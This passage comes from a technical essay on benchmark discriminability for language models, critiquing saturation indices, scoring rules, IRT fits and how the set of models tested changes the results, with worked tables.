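Guessing mostly hampers comparisons between weak models, while ambiguous questions, which lower feasibility, mostly hamper comparisons between strong ones. If the steep item were a four-option question with a guessing rate of 0.25, its information would fall from 0.42 to 0.11 at an ability of −1, but only to 0.30 at an ability of 1. A feasibility of 0.75 would swap these two results, with the larger loss at an ability of 1.

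Zhou and colleagues found that item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models had abilities well above 3.0. A model whose ability is two units above an item's difficulty will solve it about 88% of the time if a is 1 and 98% of the time if a is 2, so such models are hard to tell apart. The models in the study date from around 2024 or earlier, and the abilities of current models presumably exceed the item difficulties by even more.

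The study also ranked the benchmarks by the average properties of their items. The pattern in the two-item example appears here on a large scale:

| Benchmark | Rank by discrimination | Rank by information |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 1 | 10 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 2 | 11 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 9 | 3 |
| TheoremQA (applying theorems) | 10 | 2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 11 | 1 |

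Across all eleven benchmarks, the rank correlation between the two columns is −0.82 (recomputed from the published ranks). The information values are only in the thousandths, as expected for models far above the items' difficulty. At that distance, steep items provide the least information.

Zhou and colleagues then selected small sets of items and checked whether the resulting rankings matched human preferences, as measured by two public leaderboards on which people compare models' answers. The published correlations are consistent with rankings of seven strong and three weak models. Assuming no ties, and the same selected items for both groups, they translate into these numbers of pairs in the same order as the human ranking:

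| Items used | Pairs of strong models | Pairs with at least one weak model |
|---|---|---|
| All 41,871 | 13 of 21 | 24 of 24 |
| The 1,000 most informative | 20 of 21 | 18 of 24 |

For strong models, the selected items raised the rank correlation with human preference (Kendall's τ) from 0.24 to 0.90. The full collection had ranked the models correctly in every comparison involving a weak model, but the selected items apparently made those comparisons less reliable. A single correlation for all ten models would have shown little change, from 0.64 to 0.69.

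With only the 1,000 most discriminating items, the variance of scores across all the models, including the weak ones, was more than four times as large as with the full set of items. Among the strong models alone, it was zero to four decimal places. These items separated strong models from weak ones but barely separated the strong models from each other. They would therefore have scored highly on a spread-based index computed on the mixed set of models, despite being poor items for choosing a leading model.

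The improvement from 13 to 20 pairs is impressive, but it rests on only seven models, whose own answers helped determine which items were informative. Twelve right-or-wrong answers per item are also very little evidence for estimating four parameters. They allow only 4,096 patterns, so many of the 41,871 items must have the same pattern as another item. When Zhou and colleagues refitted their method to random subsets of the items, the item parameters stayed fairly similar, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.95. This suggests that the parameters don't depend much on which items are included, but it does not test whether other models would have produced the same parameters.

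### Treating a whole benchmark as one item

Many developers publish only total scores, which rules out fitting IRT to individual items. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by applying the two-parameter curve to entire benchmarks:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is a model's general capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope. Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because many models had scores on several benchmarks, the method could place all the models on one scale, including those with no benchmark in common.

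The research group Epoch AI uses this as the basis of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now combines 41 benchmarks, according to the group's *Overview*. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

Which of two benchmarks separates models better can depend on how capable the models are. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI, a test of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. Between capabilities of 140 and 150, the expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. Between 160 and 170, WeirdML separates models better, since the same curves give a rise of about 4 points on ARC-AGI and 11 on WeirdML.

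Ho and colleagues interpret a steep slope as a sign that a benchmark's tasks are similar in difficulty, and a shallow slope as a sign that they vary widely. But a shallow slope could also come from tasks that each have low discrimination, and we cannot tell the two cases apart from total scores. A benchmark with a wide mix of difficulties would be useful for many kinds of models, while one whose tasks discriminate poorly would not be very useful for any.

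The slope also doesn't account for noise in the scores. The LessWrong post estimates the uncertainty in a model's capability by dividing the noise in its score by the steepness of the curve at that point. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, a score of 50% would imply a capability of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% would imply 176 ± 4. This calculation assumes that scores are equally noisy everywhere, which the post describes as a poor assumption near the extremes. Epoch AI instead assumes that noise shrinks as scores approach 0% or 100%. With that assumption, the uncertainty at 95% falls to about ± 1.7, which is still more than twice the uncertainty at 50%.

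Difficulty estimates are least reliable for the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on them at first, so most scores lie on the flat part of the curve near zero, and Ho and colleagues think this makes the benchmarks look harder than they are. A single capability scale also misses specialisation. Claude models tend to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves working out where a photograph was taken. Two models with the same ECI may therefore be easy to separate on either benchmark.

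### Two kinds of saturation

As models improve, they move past the range in which a benchmark is informative. Arkoudas and Batzoglou distinguish two stages: ceiling saturation, when the strongest two or three models score about 95% or more, and discriminative saturation, when most models score above 90%. In their view, only the second makes a benchmark obsolete. Their proof-writing task from the start of this section has reached only the first stage, since four models score at least 97% but only seven of the 24 score above 90%.

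That is a sensible standard for a test meant to sort models of every level. But a company choosing among the eight leading models has little use for the fact that the task separates the other sixteen. Akhtar and colleagues, who look only at the top models, take the position of such a user. Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅, on a benchmark of n items:

- SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ √n)
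- R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE
- Saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 if the top five models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above. They class 29 of their 60 benchmarks as saturated because the index is at least 0.7, and 14 of those reach 0.9.

The formula for SE divides by √n where the usual standard error would divide by n. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a benchmark of 2,500 items and the fifth-best scores 87%. By the usual formula, the gap is 3.3 times its standard error, which is strong evidence of a real difference, but the saturation index is still 0.80, or "high". Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they did not want size to dominate the results. Some adjustment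 is reasonable, since related items provide less evidence than independent ones, but nothing suggests that 2,500 items generally provide only as much evidence as 50 independent ones.

When they used n instead, the ranking of benchmarks stayed similar (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index therefore seems more trustworthy for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated. A larger n also lowers the index even if the models' scores stay the same, which complicates their finding that larger benchmarks are less saturated.

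Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models are just as close together but still score well below the benchmark's ceiling. Five models that all score about 20% may separate again after an advance in training. The index can be high in both cases because it uses the best observed score in place of the ceiling. Readers therefore need to interpret a high value together with the scores, as they do a low DI.

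A benchmark's age is a weak guide to whether it is saturated. In the sample, 43% of benchmarks released within the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. Keeping test questions private made no apparent difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, too few to rule out a benefit. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

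Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark is valid, scores crowded near its ceiling may mean that the leading models have mastered the task, so low separation at the top is not always a fault. Models with nearly equal scores may also differ in how they reached their answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) notes that a single score discards much of the information in test transcripts, so the transcripts may still help to separate models when the scores no longer do.

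## How much does the scoring rule change the index?

The same answers from the same models can produce very different values of a discriminability index (DI) under different scoring rules. On the proof-checking task in Arkoudas and Batzoglou's worked example, DI is 0.27 when a model has to find the error in a faulty proof, but 0.19 when it only has to say whether the proof is correct (recomputed from the published scores). A wider spread is useful if it makes real differences between models easier to tell from noise. But a stricter rule can also increase the noise along with the gaps, or separate models by something other than the ability being tested.

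### Marking the verdict or the explanation

Half of the task's 300 proofs are correct, and under either rule a model earns the point for a correct proof by accepting it. For a faulty proof, rejecting it is enough under yes-or-no scoring, but under full scoring the model must also report the first error. Full scoring therefore costs models points mainly on faulty proofs that they reject for the wrong reason:

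| Model | Yes-or-no scoring | Full scoring | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 94% | 3 points |
| o3 | 92% | 82% | 10 points |
| Grok-3 | 55% | 34% | 21 points |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 23% | 28 points |

Weak models lose the most points under full scoring, so most of the extra spread is between them and the strong models. The top seven models are within 3 points of each other under yes-or-no scoring and within 5 under full scoring.

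Much of the extra spread is probably real. GPT-4o's 51% is about what a coin toss would get, and it apparently rejected more than half of the faulty proofs without finding the error. But full scoring also favors models that tend to accept proofs. A model that accepted every proof would score 50% under both rules, higher than eight of the 24 models scored under full scoring. A model that rejected every proof and never found an error would score 50% under yes-or-no scoring but zero under full scoring. So two models equally unable to check proofs could score 50 points apart under full scoring because one tends to accept and the other to reject. Separate scores for correct and faulty proofs would show how much of the spread comes from this difference.

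### How guessing shrinks the gaps

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share s of the items and guesses the rest, with a chance c of guessing correctly. Its expected score is:

s + (1 − s)c = c + (1 − c)s

If a second model knows a share t, the gap between their scores is (1 − c)(s − t). Guessing shrinks every gap by the factor 1 − c, and so shrinks DI by the same factor. Here are two invented models that know 80% and 60% of the answers to 300 items:

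| Type of question | Chance of guessing correctly | Scores | Gap | Standard error | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open answer | 0 | 80%, 60% | 20 points | 3.7 points | 5.5 |
| Four options | 0.25 | 85%, 70% | 15 points | 3.4 points | 4.5 |
| Yes or no | 0.5 | 90%, 80% | 10 points | 2.9 points | 3.5 |

The gap shrinks faster than the noise, so guessing reduces resolution as well as spread. Developers sometimes correct for guessing by converting each score to (score − c)/(1 − c). On the yes-or-no test this would restore the 20-point gap and raise DI, but it would also double the standard error. The gap would still be only 3.5 standard errors, so the comparison would be no more certain than before.

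If guessing could not earn points under full scoring on the proof-checking task, the formula would predict a yes-or-no DI of about 0.13, half the full-scoring DI of 0.27. The actual yes-or-no DI is 0.19, largely because a guessed "yes" still earns the point for a correct proof under full scoring.

### Strict and lenient marking

A stricter rule can also change which models a benchmark separates. Arkoudas and Batzoglou marked the answers to their proof-writing task twice, once with a checker that overlooks small slips in notation and once with a strict one. The previous section used the lenient scores. The table keeps the same groups of models and adds the strict DI, also recomputed:

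| Models | DI, lenient marking | DI, strict marking |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Top eight | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Middle eight | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Bottom eight | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Strict marking hardly changes the overall DI but more than triples it among the top eight models. Claude Opus 4.5's score drops only from 99% to 93%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's drops from 94% to 60%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that models are considerably better at planning a proof than at writing it out correctly in an unfamiliar notation. Strict marking therefore separates the leading models largely by how carefully they follow notation, which matters only for some uses.

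On the Indian regulation benchmark, the choice of rule also reordered the models. Pall scored the same predictions by strict matching against a reference answer, by the verdict of a small language model acting as judge, and by a combined rule that accepts an answer if either method does. The DI values are recomputed:

| Rule | Range of scores | DI | Rank of DeepSeek-R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|
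| Strict matching | 75.1–89.7% | 0.052 | 12th of 12 |
| Judge | 87.2–94.8% | 0.027 | 7th (tied) |
| Either | 94.1–98.0% | 0.013 | 1st (tied) |

The rank correlation between strict matching and the judge was −0.27, which is not evidence of a relationship in a sample of twelve models. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from tenth under strict matching to first under the judge. DeepSeek-R1-Distill came last under strict matching, but the judge reviewed 99 of its rejected answers and accepted 93.

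The judge is not a reliable standard either. In 174 cases where it disagreed with a second AI judge, a human reviewer agreed with it in only 43%. Changing how much rounding it allowed also moved LLaMA-3.3-70B from third place to tenth. Strict matching has the highest DI of the three rules, but part of the spread in its scores reflects how closely models reproduce the expected format.

### Requiring success every time

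Another way to make a metric stricter is to run each item several times and count only the items that a model solves every time. This widens gaps because small failure rates add up. Suppose two models solve each item with probability 0.9 and 0.8, every run is independent, and a benchmark has 100 items run five times each:

| Rule | Scores | Gap | Standard error | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
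| Average over the five runs | 90%, 80% | 10 points | 2.2 points | 4.5 |
| All five runs must succeed | 59%, 33% | 26 points | 6.8 points | 3.9 |
| At least one run must succeed | 99.999%, 99.97% | 0.03 points | 0.18 points | 0.2 |

Requiring five successes makes the gap 2.6 times as wide but triples the standard error. The stricter rule treats an item solved four times out of five the same as one never solved, so it discards information that the average keeps. Despite its much higher DI, it would need about a third more items to match the average's resolution.

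The result is different if the models differ in consistency. Suppose one model always solves 80 of the 100 items and never solves the other 20, while a second solves every item 80% of the time. Both average 80%, but if an item counts only when all five runs succeed, they score 80% and 33%, a gap of about 7.7 standard errors. This difference is real and important for someone who needs a task done correctly every time.

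Real models show both patterns. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, in 136 families of four closely related questions. Each model tried every question six times. The strictest score estimates how often a model would succeed in all of 16 attempts at a family, four at each question. DI, recomputed from the published scores, is 0.087 for a single attempt and 0.24 when all 16 must succeed. It is 0.004 when one success in 16 is enough, because nearly every model then scores nearly 100%.

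For GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the stricter scores improve resolution as well as spread. The last column is estimated from the published confidence intervals, treating the two models' results as independent:

| What must succeed | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gap | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 97.8% | 91.2% | 6.6 points | 4.3 |
| Four attempts at one question | 97.5% | 87.8% | 9.7 points | 5.6 |
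| Sixteen attempts across a family | 92.4% | 63.0% | 29.4 points | 6.6 |

Astra solves a question either almost every time or almost never. Opus 5.5 more often solves a question on some attempts and fails it on others, and a single-attempt score reflects only part of that weakness. Opus 5.5 also declined to answer 1.6% of the time, and counting those refusals as failures accounts for about 4 points of the 29-point gap.

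The strictest score distinguishes the two weakest models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, less reliably than a single attempt does. The gap between their scores grows only from 6.1 to 7.0 points, and measured in standard errors it shrinks from about 2.0 to 1.5. Both models fail most families, so a rule that requires 16 successes hides many of the differences between them.

### Combining several abilities

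*PRISM-VLM*, the benchmark for compact image-and-text models, widens the gaps between models' scores by testing several abilities and giving heavy weight to each model's weakest ones. It uses 6,238 items from fifteen older benchmarks to build seven tests: answering the original question, following formatting instructions, resisting false premises, answering several questions at once, sticking to a correct answer under pressure, counting, and choosing the accurate caption. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the seven results, which is 7 divided by the sum of their reciprocals.

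The harmonic mean is very sensitive to results near zero. Gemma-3-4B kept its correct answers under pressure only 1.1% of the time, and its overall score is 0.065, although the ordinary average of its seven results is 0.38. Doubling that 1.1% would raise the overall score to about 0.11. Raising its instruction following from 70% to 100% would leave the overall score almost unchanged.

The overall score separated 97.0% of model pairs, compared with at most 80% for any single older benchmark and 88.7% for the average of all fifteen. When limited to the same number of items as an older benchmark, the overall score still separated 81–88% of pairs in the five reported comparisons. On the 205 items from Mantis, a test with several images per question, the share rose from 44.0% to 81.4%.

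The researchers conclude that the metric, not the sample size, explains the advantage. That conclusion is too strong, because some of the advantage may come from extra testing. The new score uses up to seven results for each of the 205 items, or 1,435 in total, while the older benchmark uses one per item. A fairer comparison would give both metrics the same number of model responses.

The evidence for the top models is also weaker than it first appears. The range among the top five commercial models is 131% wider than the average for only three older benchmarks, which the researchers chose for their narrow ranges. Recalculated from the published scores, the range for the same five models is 9.1 points on the overall score, 11.5 on AI2D (questions about diagrams) and 12.9 on ScienceQA (school science). Among the top ten, the range is only 54% wider than the average for the three older benchmarks.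 The comparison uses only ranges, not the test of statistical separation that produced the 97.0%.

Changing how a single part is defined can change models' scores a lot without affecting separation much. The pressure test has three rounds, and only the last suggests a specific wrong answer. When the researchers counted a model as failing only if it adopted that wrong answer, Claude Haiku 4.5's score on this part rose from 0.08 to 0.78, which would raise its overall score from 0.31 to 0.61. Yet the share of separated pairs fell only from 97.0% to 95.9%. Both versions separate models well, so separation doesn't show which one better describes how models behave under pressure.

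### Giving more weight to some items

A metric can also widen gaps by giving some items more weight. Etzine, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Saturated Benchmarks*, did this with EMDM, which works in three steps:

1. A baseline model answers every item twice, once normally and once with the correct answer included in the prompt.
2. The items are sorted into 16 categories by whether the baseline's answer and its reasoning were right each time.
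3. An optimiser gives each category a weight between 0.1 and 2, favouring categories where the other models' results differ most.

"Separation" is the gap between the best model and the baseline, as a percentage of the best model's score. On ARC-Challenge, it rose from 17% to 46%. In percentage points, the gap grew from about 16 (95% against 79%) to about 40 (86% against 46%). On MMLU, separation rose only from 23% to 25%, because the models' results followed similar patterns in every category.

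Reweighting more than doubled the gap between the two models on ARC-Challenge, but it also made the scores noisier. In the published weights, 159 of the 1,166 items carry 72% of the total weight, which makes a score about as noisy as an unweighted average over 290 items. By a rough calculation that treats the models' answers as independent, the gap was about 12 standard errors before reweighting and 11 after, so reweighting probably did not make the two models easier to tell apart.

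The weight formula also counts every item on which two models get different results, regardless of which one succeeds, so it can give more weight to items that rank models in conflicting orders.

Results also depend on the choice of baseline. With Mistral 7B as the baseline, Qwen2-1.5B scored 51% and Mistral 7B scored 50%, although their ordinary scores were 71% and 79%. Etzine and colleagues explain that every model except Qwen2-1.5B does nearly perfectly on the low-weighted items, so its failures there hardly count. The baseline is probably also at a disadvantage because the heaviest weights go to items it got wrong.

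A stronger baseline helped separate the strongest models. With GPT-3.5 as the baseline, GPT-4o scored about 4 points below two other versions of GPT-4, although all three had ordinary scores of 95–96%. In the main results, which used Mistral 7B as the baseline, GPT-4o ranked first of the three. Etzine and colleagues recommend using the weakest of the models being compared as the baseline, as long as it is not a poor performer. That makes the metric hard to use on a public leaderboard, where the weakest model can change from month to month.

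### More spread or more resolution?

A sharper metric can reveal real differences between models when it uses information the old one left out, such as where a model finds the error in a proof or whether it succeeds on every attempt. A new score that can be calculated from the old one alone, such as a score corrected for guessing, only stretches the scale. Some metrics use new information but also add noise. To test whether such a metric helps, one can count how many pairs of models each scoring rule separates.

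The last column here does this for three of the benchmarks above. It is recomputed from published scores or intervals, treating models' results as independent and counting gaps of more than 1.96 standard errors. The counts are approximate, and paired tests would probably separate more pairs:

| Benchmark | Rule | DI | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checking | Yes or no | 0.19 | 214 of 276 |
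| Proof checking | Full scoring | 0.27 | 230 of 276 |
| Humanity's First Exam | One attempt | 0.087 | 109 of 153 |
| Humanity's First Exam | All 16 attempts | 0.24 | 114 of 153 |
| Indian regulation | Judge | 0.027 | 18 of 66 |
| Indian regulation | Strict matching | 0.052 | 30 of 66 |

On Humanity's First Exam, the stricter score nearly triples DI but separates only five more pairs of models. Most of the extra spread therefore widens the range of scores without distinguishing more models, though the stricter score does reveal a real difference in consistency between some models, such as Astra and Opus 5.5. Full scoring of the proof-checking task raises DI by 40% and separates 16 more pairs, a modest gain in resolution.

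The largest relative gain is on the regulation benchmark, where strict matching separates two-thirds more pairs than the judge. Those differences are unlikely to be noise, but they are partly about formatting. Pall points out that a model that ignores the expected format would cause problems for a company whose software reads answers automatically, so strict matching is the right test for that company. Someone who reads the answers themselves has much less reason to care about those differences, however reliably the benchmark detects them.

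## How far does a high index depend on the models tested?

The DI of 0.27 on Arkoudas and Batzoglou's proof-checking task describes 24 models together. For the eight models with the highest scores, DI is only 0.03. By the researchers' own bands, that moves the task from "strong discrimination" to "strongly saturated", although the 300 proofs and the scoring rule are the same. Other selections from the same table of scores give other values, all recomputed here:

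| Models in the set | DI | Band |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 0.267 | strong discrimination |
| Top eight | 0.029 | strongly saturated |
| Middle eight | 0.097 | early signs of compression |
| Bottom eight | 0.120 | healthy discrimination |
| Top eight and GPT-4o | 0.172 | healthy discrimination |
| Four best and four worst | 0.380 | strong discrimination |

Of all the sets of eight models in this table, the top eight have the lowest DI, and the four best with the four worst have the highest. Someone who can choose which eight models to test could therefore report a value in any of the four bands.

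The row with GPT-4o is perhaps the most worrying. Adding GPT-4o, which scored 23%, to the top eight models makes DI almost six times as high, even though the task separates those eight no better than before.

Allowing for noise doesn't stop the index from depending on the models tested. If a gap counts only when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, as in the previous section, the task separates 83% of pairs among all 24 models but only about 5 of 28 (18%) among the top eight. Adding GPT-4o to those eight doubles the share to 36%, because all eight score far above it.

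### How the mix of models sets the value

Suppose that a share w of the models is weak and the rest are strong. All weak models get the same score, and all strong models score higher by a gap g. Two models then differ only if one is weak and the other strong. If we draw two models at random, the chance of a weak one followed by a strong one is w(1 − w), and the chance of the opposite order is the same. So:

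DI ≈ 2w(1 − w)g

(With n models the exact value is n/(n − 1) times as large, because no model is paired with itself.)

The benchmark affects g but has no influence on w, which depends entirely on who chose the models. Here is an invented benchmark on which strong models score 90% and weak ones 40%, with 20 models in every row:

| Weak models | Strong models | DI | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | strongly saturated |
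| 2 | 18 | 0.095 | early signs of compression |
| 5 | 15 | 0.197 | healthy discrimination |
| 10 | 10 | 0.263 | strong discrimination |
| 18 | 2 | 0.095 | early signs of compression |

DI is highest when half the models are weak, and it rises fastest when the first few weak models are added to a strong set. Qian and colleagues' Discriminability Score behaves similarly, and would be about 0.08 with two weak models and 0.28 with ten.

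Real models also differ within each group. As long as the groups don't overlap, the formula needs only two more terms:

DI ≈ 2w(1 − w)g + w² × (DI among the weak) + (1 − w)² × (DI among the strong)

Here g is the gap between the two groups' average scores. A buyer choosing among strong models cares only about the DI in the last term, which has a weight of one quarter when half the models are weak. On the proof-checking task, the gap between the stronger and weaker halves of the 24 models accounts for 76% of DI, while differences among the twelve strongest account for 6%.

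### The same problem with reliability

Reliability does take noise into account, but it also depends on the models:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

Take a benchmark whose scores have a standard error of 2 points, which is about right for a model that scores 50% on 600 items. Its reliability depends on how far apart the models' true scores are:

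| Standard deviation of the models' true scores | Standard error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2 points | 100 ÷ 104 = 0.96 |
| 5 points | 2 points | 25 ÷ 29 = 0.86 |
| 2 points | 2 points | 4 ÷ 8 = 0.50 |

Each score is equally precise in all three rows, even though a reliability of 0.96 is excellent by the usual standards and 0.50 is poor. The same effect appears in the imaginary test that Terluin and colleagues used to argue against Ferguson's delta. Its true scores ran from 1 to 10 and had a variance of 8.53, while the errors had a variance of 1.38, which gave a reliability of 0.86. If the true scores had all been 4, 5 or 6, the same errors would have given a reliability of about one third.

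The standard error changes much less from one set of models to another than a reliability or a DI does, so a developer who reports only those leaves out the more stable figure. The standard error does depend somewhat on the scores. With 600 items, it is 2 points at 50% accuracy and 1.2 points at 90%. But adding a very weak model to the comparison does not lower it.

Reliability can vary less between groups than an index that counts ties. The depression scale's delta was far lower among employees than among patients, but its Cronbach's alpha, a common estimate of reliability, was 0.82 for employees and 0.90 for patients. Delta differed so much because 84.8% of the employees tied at the lowest possible score, compared with 14.7% of the patients.

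Delta depends on the questionnaire as well as the population, since it fell when Hankins scored the same people's answers more coarsely. Terluin and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that delta describes a population and no useful property of the questionnaire. But they seem right that a depression scale need not distinguish between people who have no symptoms. Similarly, a test of advanced proofs need not separate models that can't write a proof at all.

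### Two benchmarks can swap places

If a different set of models raised or lowered every benchmark's index by the same proportion, people could still use the index to rank benchmarks. But the order can also change. Take an easy and a hard benchmark, both invented, and six models:

| | Weak 1 | Weak 2 | Weak 3 | Strong 1 | Strong 2 | Strong 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmark | 40% | 60% | 80% | 96% | 97% | 98% |
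| Hard benchmark | 2% | 3% | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

Among the three weak models, DI is 0.27 on the easy benchmark and 0.01 on the hard one. Among the three strong models, the values are reversed. With all six models, both benchmarks have a DI of 0.28, but this tie depends on including exactly these models. Without the best model, the easy benchmark has the higher DI, 0.30 to 0.19. Without the worst model, the hard benchmark is ahead by the same margin.

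Two of Arkoudas and Batzoglou's tasks show this with real models. One is the proof-checking task, and the other is the proof-writing task under strict marking. The models are split into halves by their proof-checking scores, and the values are recomputed:

| Models | DI, proof checking | DI, proof writing |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Stronger twelve | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Weaker twelve | 0.19 | 0.12 |

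Across all 24 models, proof writing appears to separate models slightly better than proof checking does. Among the stronger half it separates them three times as well, but among the weaker half it does clearly worse. The stronger half averages 87% on proof checking, which leaves little room for those models to differ, while the weaker half averages only 21% on proof writing.

Proof writing separates the stronger half of the models better, while proof checking separates the weaker half better, whichever task's scores define the halves. When proof-writing scores define them, DI for the stronger half is 0.21 on proof writing and 0.09 on proof checking, and for the weaker half it is 0.11 on proof writing and 0.21 on proof checking. So neither task separates models better in general.

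### When developers choose which scores to report

In these examples, every benchmark has scores from the same models. The Benchmark Health Index does not have that advantage. Zhu and colleagues took its scores from developers' technical reports, and each developer decides which benchmarks to include. Every benchmark therefore has its own set of models. Two benchmarks show what can happen, the coding test HumanEval and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro:

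| | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a reported score | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs of models | 6 | 1,081 |
| Share of pairs counted as separated | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles | 12.4 points | 14.4 points |
| Discrimination score | 0.55 | 0.46 |

HumanEval gets a higher discrimination score than MMLU-Pro even though the models' scores on it cover a narrower range. Back-calculating from the published figures gives HumanEval an advantage of 0.11 for having all its model pairs separated and a disadvantage of only 0.02 for its narrower percentile gap. Each separated pair adds 0.075 to HumanEval's discrimination score but 0.0004 to MMLU-Pro's. If two of HumanEval's six pairs had been too close to count as separated, it would have scored below MMLU-Pro.

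A full share is much easier to get with few models. The stated threshold is 2% of the range between the best and worst scores, so fifty gaps of that size would fill the entire range. A benchmark with more than 50 models cannot have a full share, and one with 47 could have it only if the scores were almost perfectly evenly spaced.

If scores fell at random between the best and the worst, four models would all be separated 88% of the time, seven models 53% of the time, and twenty models almost never. Of the 158 benchmarks in the index, 24 have a full share. None of those 24 has more than seven models, and 20 of them have only three or four.

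(Some published shares do not fit the stated definition. EgoSchema, a video benchmark with three models, has a share of zero, although its best and worst models are about one point apart and that pair should always count. Values like this suggest that the calculation really used a fixed threshold of about two points. That would make HumanEval's full share harder to get, but on a 100-point scale the limit of 50 models would still apply.)

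Zhu and colleagues list HumanEval among the benchmarks widely regarded as saturated and write that gaps on it have narrowed "below the threshold of effective discrimination". But in their table, the gaps between all six pairs of models are above the threshold. The text and the table probably describe different models. The researchers also find that recent reports on leading models include saturated benchmarks less often, so the four models that still have a HumanEval score may differ more than the leading models would.

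Testing few models distorts the index as a whole less than it distorts the discrimination score. MMLU-Pro ranks 57th overall and HumanEval 113th, mainly because the index also rewards benchmarks that many capable models report. Small sets of models don't generally lead to high discrimination scores either. The rank correlation between the number of models and the discrimination score is 0.24, so widely reported benchmarks tend to score slightly higher. Scores based on three or four models are erratic, but not always too high.

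Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the share of separated pairs is highly sensitive to the number of models. To correct for this, they rescale each part of the discrimination score so that its values across all benchmarks run from 0 to 1. But the published shares already run from 0 to 1, so rescaling leaves them unchanged.

### What a random removal test can miss

Zhu and colleagues also tested how far their results depend on the models. They removed between 5% and 60% of the models at random, recalculated the index, and compared the new ranking of benchmarks with the original. The ranking held up well:

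| Models removed | Rank correlation with the original | Top-ten benchmarks that stayed in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | 9.1 |
| 30% | 0.97 | 8.5 |
| 60% | 0.93 | 7.6 |

This is good evidence that the overall ranking does not depend on a few particular models. It is much weaker evidence that the ranking would be similar for a different kind of model, because random removal keeps the mix of models roughly the same. If a quarter of the models are weak at the start, about a quarter of those left will be weak too.

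DI would easily pass a test that used random subsets of the models. On the proof-checking task, the average DI over every possible set of eight of the 24 models is exactly 0.267, the same as for the full set, because each pair of models appears in the same number of sets. Most random sets of eight have a DI within 0.1 of that average. But the top eight models, which many readers care about most, have a DI of 0.03. A more demanding test would remove the weakest models, or all the models from one developer.

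The published test also covers the whole index, not just discrimination, and it excludes a benchmark from any run in which fewer than three of its models remain. With 60% of the models removed, HumanEval would be included in fewer than one run in five, so the test provides little evidence about the benchmarks that depend most on individual models.

An update of the index to June 2026 provides a better test of how much it depends on the models, because newly released models are not a random sample of existing ones. Zhu and colleagues added 16 models and found a rank correlation of 0.98 between the two versions for the benchmarks in both. They report that the new models affected discrimination more than the measure of remaining headroom. However, the versions are only two months apart, and this correlation also covers the overall ranking rather than discrimination alone.

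### What a fixed set of models secures

Arkoudas and Batzoglou say that DI depends on the models tested. They recommend keeping the set of models fixed for rigorous comparisons between benchmarks, and they test the same 24 models on every task. Where a fixed set isn't feasible, they consider large differences in DI informative as long as the two sets of models overlap and are comparably diverse.

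Their own data support this. Suppose we rank the 24 models by proof-checking score and put those in odd-numbered places in one set and those in even-numbered places in another. DI is 0.27 for one set and 0.28 for the other, even though they share no models. We know these sets are comparably diverse because we split them using scores on the task itself. With two different benchmarks and two different sets of models, researchers would need some other measure of the models' abilities to tell whether the sets were comparably diverse.

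When two benchmarks are tested on the same set of models, a difference in DI must come from the items, the scoring rule or noise. That makes the comparison fair, but only for that set. Proof checking and proof writing swapped places above when the set changed, even though both tasks had the same models each time. Using a fixed set doesn't give the bands a general meaning either, since the "strong" rating for 0.27 applies only to these 24 models.

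A fixed set can also contain outliers that affect every result. Research on machine translation provides a well-known example. Researchers there judge an automatic metric by how closely its scores for a set of translation systems correlate with human ratings of the same systems. In 2020 Mathur and colleagues found that a few outlier systems, far from the rest in quality, had inflated these correlations. An invented example shows how strong the effect can be:

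| System | Human rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 31 |
| B | 71 | 33 |
| C | 72 | 30 |
| D | 73 | 32 |
| E | 40 | 10 |

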